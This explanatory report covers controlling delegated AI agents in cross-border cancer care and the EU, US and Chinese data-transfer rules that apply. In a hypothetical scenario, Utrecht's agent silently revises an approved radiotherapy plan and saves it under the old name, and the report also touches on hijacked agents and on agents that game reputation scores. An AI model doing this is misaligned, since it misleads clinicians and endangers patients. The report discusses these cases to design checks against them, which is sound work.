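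Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent handing on part of a task should pass on only the permissions that part requires. Nobody can pass on a permission they do not hold, so the orchestrating agent can give Utrecht only permissions that the hospital gave it, and Utrecht can give others only permissions that it received from the agent. Expiry times should follow the same rule, so that Utrecht's access never outlasts the agent's.

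Each party would receive a token, a signed digital record of its permissions. The token in *SentinelAgent* (2026) lists the sender, the recipient, the permitted actions, the purpose and the expiry time. It also contains a digest of the previous token, which links the tokens into a chain. The first sender must be a human. *AgentCap* (2026) describes how to check such a chain. The software works back from the last token to the first, checking each signature, whether each token stays within the limits of the one before it, and whether anyone has revoked any of them. It does not rely on earlier checks.

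Recording the chain of delegation does not by itself limit anyone's authority. *Bounded Agents* (2026) explains that existing extensions of OAuth, a common standard for letting one application act on a user's behalf in another, can record who acted for whom without reducing permissions at each step. An auditor in Lyon could trace every handover correctly and still find that Utrecht had access to the patient's entire medical record.

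Narrowing is not yet an established standard. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes it as a design intuition shared by a few early sources. *InterSAGE* (2026) compares several competing formats for delegation chains. Two organisations may be unable to check each other's tokens unless they agree on a format.

Narrowing can also remove information someone needs to notice a mistake. With only a scan and a list of dose limits, Utrecht could not tell that the scan predates the chemotherapy. The hospital should therefore restrict Utrecht's actions more tightly than its access to information, and include the date of the last chemotherapy cycle in the request.

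### Conditions, depth and several approvers

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, distinguish six forms of delegation. In full delegation, the agent can do everything the person can, which would be reckless for treatment planning. Scoped delegation covers only some actions or records, and temporal delegation expires. The other three forms address problems that arise between organisations:

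- Conditional delegation is valid only while a stated condition holds. Utrecht's permission could depend on the scan being more recent than the last chemotherapy cycle.
- Depth-bounded delegation limits how many times a task can be handed on. With a limit of one, the orchestrating agent may pass dose planning to Utrecht. Utrecht then has a limit of zero and may not pass it to anyone.
- Group delegation requires several people to approve, for example the physicist in Utrecht and the radiation oncologist in Lyon.

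Ibrahim and Li's model lets an agent open a record only if a human has permission to open it, an unbroken chain of valid delegations leads from that human to the agent, and the agent is working in a session that covers the record. Ibrahim and Li prove that the model never grants an agent access otherwise, provided the hospital's existing permission rules meet certain technical conditions. The proof does not show that the human was right to delegate.

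The core model leaves out two of the forms that matter most in Lyon. A designer can add a small depth limit with extra rules, but a separate trusted component has to count the approvers. Ibrahim and Li also assume that one central authority, which all the agents can reach, checks every request. The hospital, the company in Boston and the centre in Utrecht share no such authority, so they would have to create one or let each organisation check requests to its own systems.

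### What the tests measured

Ibrahim and Li tested their model's speed on artificial data that imitated the permissions in Google Drive and Slack. The largest test had 1,000 users and about 786,000 recorded relationships. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds, a negligible delay for a chemotherapy order, although the average check in that test took 2.2 times as long as it did without the delegation rules.

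In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) measured how much damage a hijacked agent could do. They wrote a broker, a program that issues tokens with narrowed permissions and checks every action against them, and ran 2,000 random scenarios in an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions. When agents passed on their credentials unchanged, a hijacked subordinate agent could carry out all 8,100 actions. With the broker, it could carry out 1.5 on average, largely because the broker is designed to block everything outside the assigned task. A hospital would still have to describe each task correctly, which the experiment did not test.

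Dantuluri and Sundi also examined four widely used tools for building or connecting agents. Three had no built-in limits on delegated authority. The fourth, the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to other software, can issue short-lived tokens for a single server but does not narrow the authority they grant at each handover. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, so independent replication would be valuable.

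There is less clinical evidence. *ClinGuard* (2026) describes a layer of fixed rules that checks an agent's concrete actions, such as writing orders or sending referrals. Its developers ran worked examples on past patient records but did not use it in live care, and they do not claim that it improves safety or reduces workload. These experiments support using narrow permissions to contain a faulty or hijacked agent, but provide no evidence that patients receive better treatment as a result.

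### A permission table for the Lyon case

Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, sort an agent's possible actions into those it may carry out alone, those it may only propose, and those it may never carry out. In their example, an agent that coordinates hospital discharges may read the chart and compare medication lists alone, and may draft discharge instructions for a clinician, but may never sign a discharge order. They developed the scheme with two experienced practitioners and have not yet tested it in a real system.

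The table below applies the same idea to Lyon, assuming that Utrecht and the laboratory use their own agents and that the law allows the data to leave France. The time limits are illustrative.

| Agent and task | May read | May write | May delegate | Permission expires | Must return to the approver in Lyon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrating agent, planning | This patient's cancer notes, results, scans and medication | Drafts only | Dose planning to Utrecht and interpretation to the laboratory, with no further handover | When the oncologist adopts or rejects the plan, or after 14 days | Any other recipient, or a scan older than the last chemotherapy cycle |
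| Laboratory's agent, interpretation | The tumour's sequencing data and the oncologist's question | One interpretation | Nothing | On delivery, or after 7 days | A request for more of the record |
| Utrecht's agent, dose planning | One named scan, the organ outlines, the prescribed dose and the date of the last chemotherapy | One dose plan | Nothing | On delivery, or after 5 days | A different scan, a changed dose limit or any revision after approval |
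| Orchestrating agent, sending the drug order | The signed order and the results it depends on | That order, once | Nothing | When the order has gone, or 24 hours after the signature | Any change to the drug, dose or date, or a result outside the oncologist's limits |

Reading and delegating need separate columns because, as Zhou and Zhang point out, permission to read a document does not include permission to send it to someone else. The orchestrating agent may read all of the patient's cancer notes but send the laboratory only the sequencing data and the question.

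The orchestrating agent appears twice because it needs different permissions at different times. While planning, it can read widely but cannot send an order. Once the oncologist has signed, it can send one order but read very little. An instruction hidden in a document that the agent reads during planning therefore cannot make it order a drug.

### When Utrecht changes the plan after approval

Suppose that on Monday the physicist in Utrecht checks the dose plan and the radiation oncologist in Lyon approves it. On Tuesday, Utrecht's agent calculates that one beam would take too long to deliver, and it revises the plan. The new version still meets every dose limit but moves some of the radiation from the oesophagus to the heart. The agent saves it under the old name without alerting the physicist. On Wednesday, the orchestrating agent finds a plan with that name marked as approved and sends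 it to the treatment machine in Lyon.

A system that checks only identities would let this plan through, because both agents and the radiation oncologist's signature are genuine. According to the table, Utrecht's permission to write ended on Monday. Lyon can't enforce this if the plan stays on a server in Utrecht, so the hospital should keep its own copy of every plan it approves.

Just before loading the plan onto the treatment machine, the Lyon hospital's software computes a digest of the plan and compares it with the one the radiation oncologist signed. The two differ, so the approval is void and the software blocks the plan. The physicist and the radiation oncologist then have to review the revised version, ideally with the differences marked.

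Software outside the agent has to make this comparison. Dantuluri and Sundi consider the language model the easiest part of the system to attack, and argue that it should never decide what it is allowed to do. If the orchestrating agent compared the versions itself, it might dismiss the change as a minor technical correction.

A gateway like Pollishetty and Cargill's would instead carry out the stored version from Monday. That would be safe for a payment but not necessarily for radiotherapy, because Utrecht might have revised the plan to correct a dangerous error. When two versions exist, the hospital should stop and ask which one to use.

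The digest should cover the prescribed dose, the beam settings and the identity of the scan, and leave out details such as the time someone last saved the file. Including such details would make the software void approvals over trivial changes, and doctors would get used to reapproving plans without looking.

Comparing digests cannot detect that a plan is out of date. If a new scan on Tuesday shows a much smaller tumour, Monday's plan is unchanged and its digest still matches. The approval must therefore also require that the record contains no scan newer than the one in the plan. Checking this before the request leaves Lyon would also catch an agent that selects an old scan when a newer one exists. If nobody has scanned the patient since chemotherapy, only comparing the scan date with the treatment dates will reveal that the scan is out of date.

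### What signed reports and credentials leave open

If A hires B and B hires C, A may be unable to monitor C. Tomašev and colleagues propose that B monitor C and send A a signed report on C's work. One of their examples is a report that a subtask is complete with a quality score of 0.87. A then relies on B's ability to monitor C, which an independent body could certify.

A signature on such a report shows who wrote it and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the report is true. If the orchestrating agent reports that Utrecht's plan meets all dose limits, the radiation oncologist does not know which scan Utrecht used. She needs Utrecht's original report as well as the agent's summary. The framework requires B to pass on the full set of signed reports with its final result, but B may not want to reveal its suppliers to its client.

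Tomašev and colleagues also suggest using cryptographic proofs to show that a party has run a specified program correctly on given data, without revealing the data. Such a proof could confirm Utrecht's calculation, but it would do so even if the calculation used the old scan.

Credentials have a similar limitation. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, point out that someone could register an agent, build a good reputation for it and then secretly replace its model. Some credentials, including the kind that Dantuluri and Sundi's broker uses, identify the computing environment an agent runs in but not the model. Ramil and colleagues propose combining a fingerprint of the model, a record of its behaviour over time, cryptographic keys and a time-limited delegation from a responsible human. This could help Lyon detect that Utrecht's agent has changed, but an unchanged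 model may still plan lung radiotherapy badly.

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) describes a stricter check, in which an agent must collect separately signed confirmations from the patient's record, a drug interaction service and a register of prescribing licences before it may prescribe a controlled drug. Each confirmation applies to one request and expires. The confirmations would prevent an unlicensed prescription or a known interaction, but a drug can receive all three and still be the wrong choice for the patient.

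A reputation score is also weak evidence of competence. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could raise its score by accepting only simple tasks. Before relying on Utrecht's agent, the hospital should have it plan treatment for past lung cases, including difficult ones, and have the hospital's own specialists judge the plans.

Contracts may not cover everyone in the chain either. If Utrecht hires an outside firm for difficult plans, the hospital in Lyon has no agreement with that firm and may have no right to see its records. In the framework, the hospital would hold Utrecht responsible, and Utrecht would turn to the firm. This helps settle who pays afterwards, but it does not give the radiation oncologist the information she needs before treatment. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest fixed points in a chain where a party must either accept full liability for everything further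 down or stop and ask the human for new authority. For a treatment action, the hospital should insist that the party stop and ask, since compensation does not undo harm to the patient.

Revoking the Utrecht centre's permission would not stop its work on a scan it already has, so the hospital also needs an agreement that obliges the centre to stop.

### What the written agreement should contain

The hospital needs an agreement with each organisation in the chain. The AI Act's rules on supplier contracts do not cover a centre that the hospital hires directly, so the parties have to write these terms themselves:

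- The permission table, as an annex, with a rule that nobody may widen a permission or extend its period without the hospital's approval.
- A ban on subcontracting without the hospital's written consent. Any subcontractor has to accept the same terms and give the hospital direct access to its records of the case.
- A definition of a changed plan, and a rule that any such change voids the approval. The agreement should specify the token format, what the digest covers and which system compares the versions.
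- An original signed report from whoever did the work. Utrecht's report should identify the scan and its date, the software and model versions, and the person who checked the plan.
- Advance notice of any change to a model or to planning software, with time for the hospital to repeat its test on past cases.
- A procedure for stopping work, with a contact who is always available, a deadline for confirming that work has stopped, and instructions for the data already sent.
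- A right for the physicist in Utrecht to refuse a request or question a doctor in Lyon directly, without going through the agent and without a penalty for the delay.

The last term protects the patient as well as the physicist. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents in a long chain may pass on any request that breaks no explicit rule, even when the context should make them suspicious. A physicist who can phone the radiation oncologist and ask why the scan predates the chemotherapy may catch an error that the automated checks missed.

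The agreement should also say what happens when the systems fail. If Lyon cannot check whether an approval is still valid, the agent should not send the order or the plan. For a patient in the middle of radiotherapy, staff need a manual procedure in which a physicist compares the plan with the hospital's approved copy and the radiation oncologist confirms it.

A single hospital may not be able to negotiate all of these terms with a company that offers every customer the same contract. If the company in Boston will not disclose its subcontractors or pass on original reports, the hospital can remove the agent's permission to delegate. Staff in Lyon would then send the request to Utrecht themselves and receive the plan directly.

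## Using European patients' data across borders

The permission table for the Lyon case depends on the assumption that the patient's data may leave France. Two EU regulations determine whether this is allowed. The GDPR applies now, while the European Health Data Space (EHDS), a 2025 regulation on sharing electronic health data, will apply in stages from March 2027. Raj (2026) explains in *Understanding the European Health Data Space* that the EHDS adds rules and infrastructure for health data without replacing the GDPR. Under both regulations, a hospital has to establish the purpose of using the data before it considers where to send them.

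### Treating the patient and training the agent

When the orchestrating agent reads the Lyon patient's results to plan the next drug, that is primary use, because the data are used to treat the person they describe. If the company in Boston later trains a new version of its agent on the same results, that is secondary use. The European Parliament's *European Health Data Space* also counts research, policymaking and official statistics as secondary use.

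Under the GDPR, anyone who handles personal data needs a legal basis from Article 6. Health data also need an exception from Article 9, which otherwise prohibits their use. A public hospital in Lyon that is treating a patient can rely on its public task under Article 6 and on Article 9(2)(h), which allows health data to be used for diagnosis and care by people under a duty of professional secrecy. The hospital therefore doesn't usually need the patient's consent under the GDPR to let an agent draft a treatment plan, although it still needs consent to the treatment itself. French rules on medical confidentiality can require the patient's agreement before information goes outside the care team.

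The GDPR's exception for medical treatment does not cover training an AI model on patients' data. A company's commercial interest may be a sufficient legal basis under Article 6, but it is not among the exceptions in Article 9. The company would normally need the patient's explicit consent or a research exception in EU or national law.

Technical support is harder to classify. An engineer who investigates why the agent chose an old scan for a patient is helping with that patient's treatment. If the engineer then adds the case to a training set, the same data are being used for a different purpose. The contract should therefore define where support ends.

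### Controllers and processors in a chain

The hospital in Lyon is the controller, because it decides why and how to use the patient's data. The company in Boston is a processor as long as it handles the data only on the hospital's behalf. Article 28 requires a contract between them that covers the hospital's instructions, confidentiality, security, audits, and the return or deletion of the data when the service ends.

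A processor also needs the controller's authorisation before it brings in another processor. If the agent sends the patient's notes to a language model on another company's servers, that company is normally a further processor. A hospital that thinks it has one American processor may have several, and should ask for the full list.

An organisation's legal role depends more on what it does than on its title in the contract. If the company in Boston decides for itself to train on the records, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis.

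The roles of the laboratory and the centre in Utrecht are less clear. The centre is probably a controller if its physicist exercises professional judgement and keeps a file on the patient. If it only runs planning software to the hospital's specifications, it is closer to a processor. Two organisations that decide together why and how to process the data are joint controllers, and must agree which of them will respond when the patient asks for a copy.

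### When viewing data counts as a transfer

The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data out of the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. It does not define a transfer. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, considers that a transfer occurs when a sender subject to the GDPR discloses personal data, or makes them available, to a separate controller or processor outside the EEA.

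Showing data on a screen counts as making them available. If a support engineer in Boston opens a patient's log on a server in Paris, the transfer rules apply even if she downloads nothing. An oncologist from Lyon who opens the same log at a conference in Boston makes no transfer, because she is part of the hospital and not a separate recipient.

Cascini, Valenzano and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on international and third country access*, are more cautious about research under the EHDS. They write that remote access "may qualify" as a transfer, depending on how the system works and what the user can see, such as only totals or individual records. The guideline comes from TEHDAS2, an EU-funded project in which national health bodies prepare for the EHDS. It is not binding, does not represent the Commission's position and covers only secondary use, so a hospital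 can't cite it as authority for letting support staff view a treatment log.

Removing the patient's name may not take the log outside the GDPR either. Hunton's *Advocate General Issues Opinion on Dynamic IP Addresses and GDPR Compensation Claims* describes an Opinion of 5 November 2026 by an adviser to the Court of Justice. He concluded that an internet address can be personal data for a recipient that has realistic means of identifying the person, and for a sender that knew or should have known about those means. The Opinion doesn't bind the Court and concerns website visitors, but the reasoning fits a log with a code in place of a name. If the company could identify the patient from the treatment dates and a rare mutation, the hospital should treat the log as personal data.

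Agents can also make transfers that nobody planned, for example by including a patient's details in a query to an online drug-interaction service outside the EEA. The agent's permission table should therefore include such services and give the country of every recipient.

### Routes out of the EEA

A hospital should first check for an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data well enough. According to Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge*, the protection must be "essentially equivalent" to that in the EU. If the country has an adequacy decision, the hospital needs no further safeguards for the transfer itself, but it still needs a legal basis and a processor contract.

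The adequacy decision for the United States covers only organisations that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework by publicly committing to its principles. Members must be under the jurisdiction of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, or the Department of Transportation. This generally excludes non-profits. The company in Boston can probably join, but a non-profit hospital's laboratory may not be able to. The hospital in Lyon should look up each recipient in the framework's public register.

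If no adequacy decision covers the recipient, the hospital can use standard contractual clauses, which the Commission has drafted in separate versions for controllers and processors. The hospital must also assess whether the law and practice of the recipient's country would stop the recipient from keeping to the clauses, and add protection if necessary. Encryption with a key held in Lyon protects a stored backup, but not notes that the agent in Boston has to read to plan treatment.

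Article 49 has narrow exceptions for when neither route is available. One covers a patient who cannot consent and whose life depends on the transfer, such as an unconscious traveller whose records an American hospital needs. Another covers explicit consent after a warning about the risks, though consent is hardly free if the patient's treatment depends on it. A hospital that sends data to Boston every day should not rely on these exceptions.

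The transfer rules can apply to American patients' data too. In the Sacramento version of the case, the centre in Utrecht must follow the GDPR while it handles the scan, and sending the dose plan back to California is a transfer under those rules.

### How secure the EU-US framework is

The EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework was valid in November 2026. The Court of Justice had struck down its two predecessors, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020, because American surveillance did not meet EU standards for privacy and redress (WilmerHale, *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*, 2025).

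The Commission adopted the current adequacy decision on 10 July 2023. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul it. He objected that American intelligence agencies may collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. Bossi Malafosse reports in *Appeal seeking annulment of the Data Privacy Framework dismissed* that the court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *EU General Court Upholds EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*, the court held that judicial review after collection is enough and that the Data Protection Review Court, an American body set up to hear such complaints, provides it.

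Latombe has appealed, asking the Court of Justice to set aside the judgment and annul the adequacy decision (EUR-Lex, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe against the judgment*, 2025). Nash (2025), in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, called the framework politically fragile and vulnerable to changes in Washington.

One such change came on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, upheld the president's removal of an FTC commissioner without cause. Mondaq's *Adekvansbeslutet för dataöverföringar mellan EU och USA utmanas* explains that the adequacy decision presupposes independent supervision of the certified companies, much of which falls to the FTC. It also notes that the General Court judged the level of protection at the time the Commission adopted the decision, so the court's 2025 ruling does not settle whether protection is adequate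 now. In July, the EDPB asked the Commission for a review.

In *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, Duball (2026) reported on 19 November that EU and US officials saw no threat to the framework, which had more than 3,700 participants. These officials run the framework, so their confidence is weak evidence of how the Court will rule. Max Schrems, the activist whose cases ended both of its predecessors, was preparing a new challenge but had not yet filed it.

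How well standard clauses would protect the hospital depends on why the framework falls. A Commission official quoted by Duball pointed out that *Slaughter* mainly concerns the supervision of companies, and that standard clauses rely on other institutions for enforcement. If the framework fell because of *Slaughter* alone, the clauses could replace it. Latombe's appeal concerns government access to data, which the hospital also has to assess when it uses the clauses. If he wins, the hospital might have no workable way to transfer data that the agent must read in plain form.

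When the Court annulled Privacy Shield, it allowed no grace period. A hospital with patients halfway through chemotherapy should therefore sign standard contractual clauses in advance, and also have a tested way to run the agent in the EU or plan treatment without it.

### Sharing records for treatment under the EHDS

A doctor treating someone from another EU member state may be unable to open the patient's history because national record systems developed separately. Under the regulation, hospitals will exchange records through MyHealth@EU. Each hospital connects to a national contact point, and a central platform links the contact points. The contact points are joint controllers for the exchange, and the Commission, which runs the platform, is their processor.

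The EHDS has been in force since March 2025, but most of its duties apply later.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2027 | The regulation in general, including the articles on storage and on transfers outside the EU |
| 26 March 2029 | Exchange of patient summaries, electronic prescriptions and records of dispensed drugs; most rules on secondary use |
| 26 March 2031 | Exchange of medical images, test results and discharge reports; secondary use of genetic and clinical trial data |
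| 26 March 2035 | Countries outside the EU can apply to join the network for secondary use |

MyHealth@EU will not connect the company in Boston to French records. A non-EU country's contact point can join if it meets equivalent technical and legal requirements and the transfers comply with the GDPR, but the regulation has no such provision for individual companies.

If the company markets its agent as interoperable with the regulation's standard components for record systems, it must meet requirements on data formats and access logs. The logs must identify the healthcare provider and the specific person who opened a record, the categories and origin of the data, and the time. The logging requirements do not mention software agents, so if an agent worked through the oncologist's account, the log could show her opening records that only the agent had opened. Keeping the agent on its own account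 would let auditors tell its activity from hers.

Article 86 allows member states to require healthcare providers to store the main categories of treatment data within the EU. Under Article 90, member states may also add conditions or limits on transfers abroad. France already has such rules. Cascini and colleagues report that it combines its Public Health Code with certification for companies that host health data, keeps the data in the EU, and prefers remote access to sending copies. In the same survey, the Netherlands reported that it relies on the GDPR alone. The hospital in Lyon and the centre in Utrecht may therefore face different rules for storing the same scan.

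Storing a patient's record in France does not determine who may access it. If an engineer in Boston opens the record remotely, that access may comply with the storage requirement and still need a legal mechanism for transferring the data to the United States.

### Training on European records

From March 2029, a company that wants to train an agent on European health records can apply for a data permit from a health data access body, the national authority for secondary use of health data. The application must explain the purpose, the data needed, the safeguards and who would have access. The authority has three months to decide and may take three more. If it grants the permit, it collects the data from hospitals and other holders.

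The regulation permits using the data to train, test and evaluate algorithms if this is part of health research that contributes to public health or to the quality and safety of care. It does not exclude commercial companies. It prohibits using the data for decisions that harm the people concerned, for discrimination in jobs, insurance or credit, for advertising, and for harmful products. The company in Boston could therefore ask to train its treatment agent on hospital records, but could not use them to sell risk scores to life insurers.

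The authority provides anonymised data unless the applicant shows that anonymised data would not serve the purpose. In that case, it provides pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the patient's identity. The authority or a trusted third party keeps the key to the codes. The company works on the data in a secure processing environment, a closed computer system that only the people named in the permit may enter. The system records what they do. Users may take out results but not personal data. A permit lasts up to ten years and can be extended once, by up to ten more.

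A trained model may retain parts of its training data. The EDPB said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. The authority would therefore need to test whether anyone could extract patient details from the agent's model before letting it leave the environment.

Patients can opt out of secondary use under the European Health Data Space (EHDS) at any time without giving a reason. Opting out does not undo permits that an authority has already issued, and member states may override it for certain public purposes. Because the opt-out applies only to the EHDS, a patient in Lyon who wants to refuse all reuse may have to object to other research separately. Member states may also set stricter rules for genetic data, which could affect the tumour sequencing data.

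### Access from outside the EU

A company established in Boston will be able to apply for a permit only if the United States qualifies. The US could qualify by joining HealthData@EU, the network for secondary use of health data, but no earlier than 2035. It could also qualify if the Commission formally finds that it gives EU applicants access to American health data on terms no more restrictive than the EU's own. Cascini and colleagues give no date for such findings. The company might instead apply through a subsidiary in Paris, but the transfer rules could still apply if an engineer named in the permit logs in from Boston.

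Article 87 requires the authorities and their contractors to store and process the data in the EU or in a place covered by an adequacy decision. Standard contractual clauses are not an alternative. If the Court of Justice annulled the EU-US framework, a secure processing environment in Boston would no longer be lawful, even with a contract that would be sufficient for treatment data.

These provisions are law, although some do not apply yet. The April 2026 guideline only recommends how authorities should use them. Cascini and colleagues advise keeping personal data in environments inside the EU and judging each form of remote access by what the user can see. They also argue that a country offering EU researchers only fully anonymised data would fail the reciprocity condition, because the EU offers pseudonymised records under controls. The Commission decides on reciprocity and may disagree.

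### The data flows in the Lyon case

The table shows what each flow needs now, before the main EHDS duties apply.

| Data flow | Purpose | Transfer out of the EEA | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan and dose request, from Lyon to Utrecht | Treatment | No | The treatment exception in Article 9; a written agreement on roles; only the data the plan needs |
| Notes and results, from Lyon to the company in Boston | Treatment | Yes | A processor contract; membership of the EU-US framework or standard clauses; compliance with French hosting rules |
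| Sequencing data, from Lyon to the laboratory in Boston | Treatment | Yes | A written agreement on roles; membership of the framework or standard clauses |
| Log on a European server, opened by staff in Boston | Technical support | Yes, if the company could identify the patient | The same transfer route as the notes; instructions that limit who may look, at what and for how long |
| The patient's record, reused to train the agent | Secondary use | Yes, if data go to Boston or staff there can see them | A separate legal basis, such as explicit consent or a research exception, and a transfer route |

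Sending the scan to Utrecht is legally the simplest flow, provided the centre doesn't pass it to a planning service outside the EEA. From 2031, the scan could travel through MyHealth@EU. Radiotherapy plans are not on the regulation's list of main data categories, so the hospital and the centre will probably still need their own connection for the plan.

The hospital can avoid most routine transfers of the notes by requiring the company to run the agent, including its language model, on servers in the EU. It would then need a legal route for transfers mainly to cover support staff outside the EU. The company could reduce that need by leaving clinical details out of its logs and employing a support team in Europe. If only an engineer in Boston can fix a fault, the hospital can give the engineer access to the relevant log for an hour and record what they view.

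This solution does not work for the laboratory, because its specialists in Boston have to see the sequencing data. Replacing the patient's name with a code reduces the risk but does not remove it, since genetic data alone can identify a person. The hospital should first find out whether a European laboratory offers the same interpretation.

The contract with the company should prohibit training on the patient's record without separate written permission. Otherwise, a general right to "improve the service" could be read as permission to train. From March 2029, the company will be able to apply for a data permit, but a permit would not allow it to reuse the copy it received for treatment. The company would have to work with the data that the authority provides in the secure environment.

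### Strict limits or easier access

Those who favour strict limits can point out that nobody can recall health data after a leak, and that patients cannot change their genomes as they would a leaked password. Cascini and colleagues warn that enforcement is harder outside the EEA, so fines may deter foreign users less. Even data without names can identify patients with very rare diseases, and the EHDS allows special protection for such data when they leave the EU.

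The first argument for easier access is that some patients receive worse care because information is missing. Raj notes that doctors often lack the records of patients from other member states, and that legal and technical barriers keep researchers from using much useful data. The pandemic showed how much health authorities depend on data from abroad. Complying with the rules also costs money, since any transfer outside the EEA can require legal assessments and extra security. In Cascini and colleagues' survey, officials complained that national rules differ and that the boundary between anonymous and personal data is unclear.

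Storing patients' data in the EU does not always keep it from American authorities, because American law can require an American company to hand over data it controls on servers abroad. If a company in Boston holds the encryption keys to a record stored in Paris, it can be required to hand over that record.

The case for strict limits is stronger when the data is used to train the agent. No patient is waiting for the next version, and the company can bring its software to a secure environment in Europe. Access to data there could also benefit French patients, because an agent trained only on American records may suit them less well.

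When data is needed for treatment, a strict rule against sending it abroad can harm the patient it is meant to protect. If only the laboratory in Boston can interpret a rare mutation, refusing to send the sequencing data could lead doctors to choose the wrong drug. The hospital should send what the laboratory needs, including the clinical context, under the safeguards above.

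## Using patient data from the United States and China across borders

When the hospital in Sacramento sends a scan to Utrecht, American law does not require it to check how well the Netherlands protects personal data. HIPAA, the main federal law on the privacy of health records, governs who may receive patients' data and on what terms, but has no general ban on sending the data abroad. The limits on where data may go come from state storage laws and a Justice Department rule aimed at six countries. China's rules are stricter, and hospitals there need a legal route for almost every export of health data.

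### What HIPAA requires of the agent's supplier

HIPAA binds most American hospitals, doctors and insurers, and the companies that handle patient data for them, called "business associates". The company in Boston is a business associate, so the hospital must sign a business associate agreement with it before the agent opens a record. According to Hunton, the agreement must set out how the company may use and disclose the data, and require the company to protect it. The company must bind its own suppliers, such as the host of its language model, to the same restrictions.

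The company generally may not train its products on identifiable records without the patients' authorisation. However, HIPAA stops applying to records once they are de-identified by one of two approved methods, and a business associate may de-identify them if its agreement allows it. A hospital that wants to keep its patients' data out of a training set should therefore prohibit both training on the data and de-identifying it for training.

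HIPAA also limits most uses and disclosures to the "minimum necessary" for the purpose. This limit does not apply when a hospital discloses data to another health care provider for treatment, or when a provider requests data for treatment. The hospital in Sacramento may therefore send the physicist in Utrecht more of the patient's history than the dose calculation requires. The hospital also does not need a business associate agreement to disclose data to a provider who is treating the patient.

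The company in Boston is not a health care provider, even though its agent helps to plan treatment, so the hospital should assume that the minimum necessary rule covers the agent's access. The agent still needs a lot of data to plan chemotherapy, including kidney function, current medication and the dates of earlier cycles, but it probably doesn't need the patient's billing history.

The US Department of Health and Human Services, which enforces HIPAA, allows hospitals to store patient records on foreign servers if they have a business associate agreement with the cloud company and meet HIPAA's other requirements. Hospitals must consider the servers' location in their risk analysis, because in some countries hacking may be more common and privacy terms may be harder to enforce.

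### The Justice Department's rule on bulk data

The rule, 28 CFR Part 202, implements an executive order of February 2024 and took effect on 8 April 2025. The Department of Justice warns that hostile governments can buy or access Americans' health and genetic data through ordinary business deals. CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule* lists the "countries of concern" as China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba.

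The rule also applies to "covered persons" linked to these countries. They include companies at least half owned by such a country or by other covered persons, and foreign individuals who live mainly in one of these countries. The centre in Utrecht would be a covered person if a Chinese company owned half of it, even though the Netherlands is not on the list.

The rule applies only to "bulk" data. According to L&E Global's *USA*, the count covers the preceding 12 months and combines all transactions between the same two parties.

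| Data about people in the US | Bulk threshold | If a covered person gets access as a supplier, employee or investor |
|---|---|---|
| Human genomic data | More than 100 people | Prohibited |
| Other "omic" data, such as large-scale protein measurements | More than 1,000 people | Prohibited |
| Personal health data | More than 10,000 people | Restricted: allowed only under security conditions |

Occidental College's *DOJ Sensitive Data Rule* uses "or more" for the thresholds, but the regulation uses "more than", so a company should not plan to stop at exactly 10,000 patients.

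Selling or licensing bulk data to a covered person is data brokerage, which the rule prohibits for every category in the table. A restricted transaction can go ahead if the American party applies the required security measures. PolicyRisk adds that companies in such transactions must run a compliance programme, commission annual audits and meet reporting requirements. The Federal Register's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) also requires an American company that licenses bulk patient data to a firm in any other foreign country to prohibit that firm by contract from passing the data on to a country of concern.

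Suppose the company in Boston hires a software firm in Shanghai to fix faults in its agent, and gives the firm a login to its support system. In March, the system holds logs about 9,990 American patients, with no genetic results. This is below the threshold, so the rule doesn't cover the contract. In April, logs about 20 more patients bring the total to 10,010, and the contract becomes a restricted transaction. This is true even if the firm has opened only five logs, because access includes the ability to read data. It would also be true if the logs were divided between two systems, because the rule counts the logs together.

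The company can cross a threshold much sooner if it handles cancer patients' data. The rule's definition of genomic data includes the results of genetic tests, so a written note that a tumour has an EGFR mutation may count. If the system held such results for more than 100 patients, it would exceed the genomic threshold, and the rule would prohibit the Shanghai firm's access whatever security the company used.

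The Justice Department's rule covers anonymised and encrypted data too. If the company de-identifies patient records, HIPAA no longer applies to them, but the rule still governs who may see them.

Exempt activities include federal government business, including government-funded research, and routine administration within a corporate group, such as payroll. Exemptions also cover clinical investigations regulated by the FDA and certain data needed to get a drug or device authorised in a country of concern. There is no general exemption for treatment. A hospital that asks a specialist in Shanghai about one patient is normally far below the thresholds, but a supplier that serves many hospitals may not be.

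### State rules on where records are stored

Since 1 January 2026, health care organisations covered by Texas's SB 1188 have had to keep electronic health records physically in the United States or its territories, including records held by a cloud company or created before the law. The act also requires review of AI-written records, which matters to approvers, and allows access to Texas residents' records only for people who need the information for their work in treatment, payment or health care operations. Training a commercial agent would be hard to fit into these purposes. An organisation that knowingly uses patient data for financial gain in violation of the act faces a penalty of up to $250,000.

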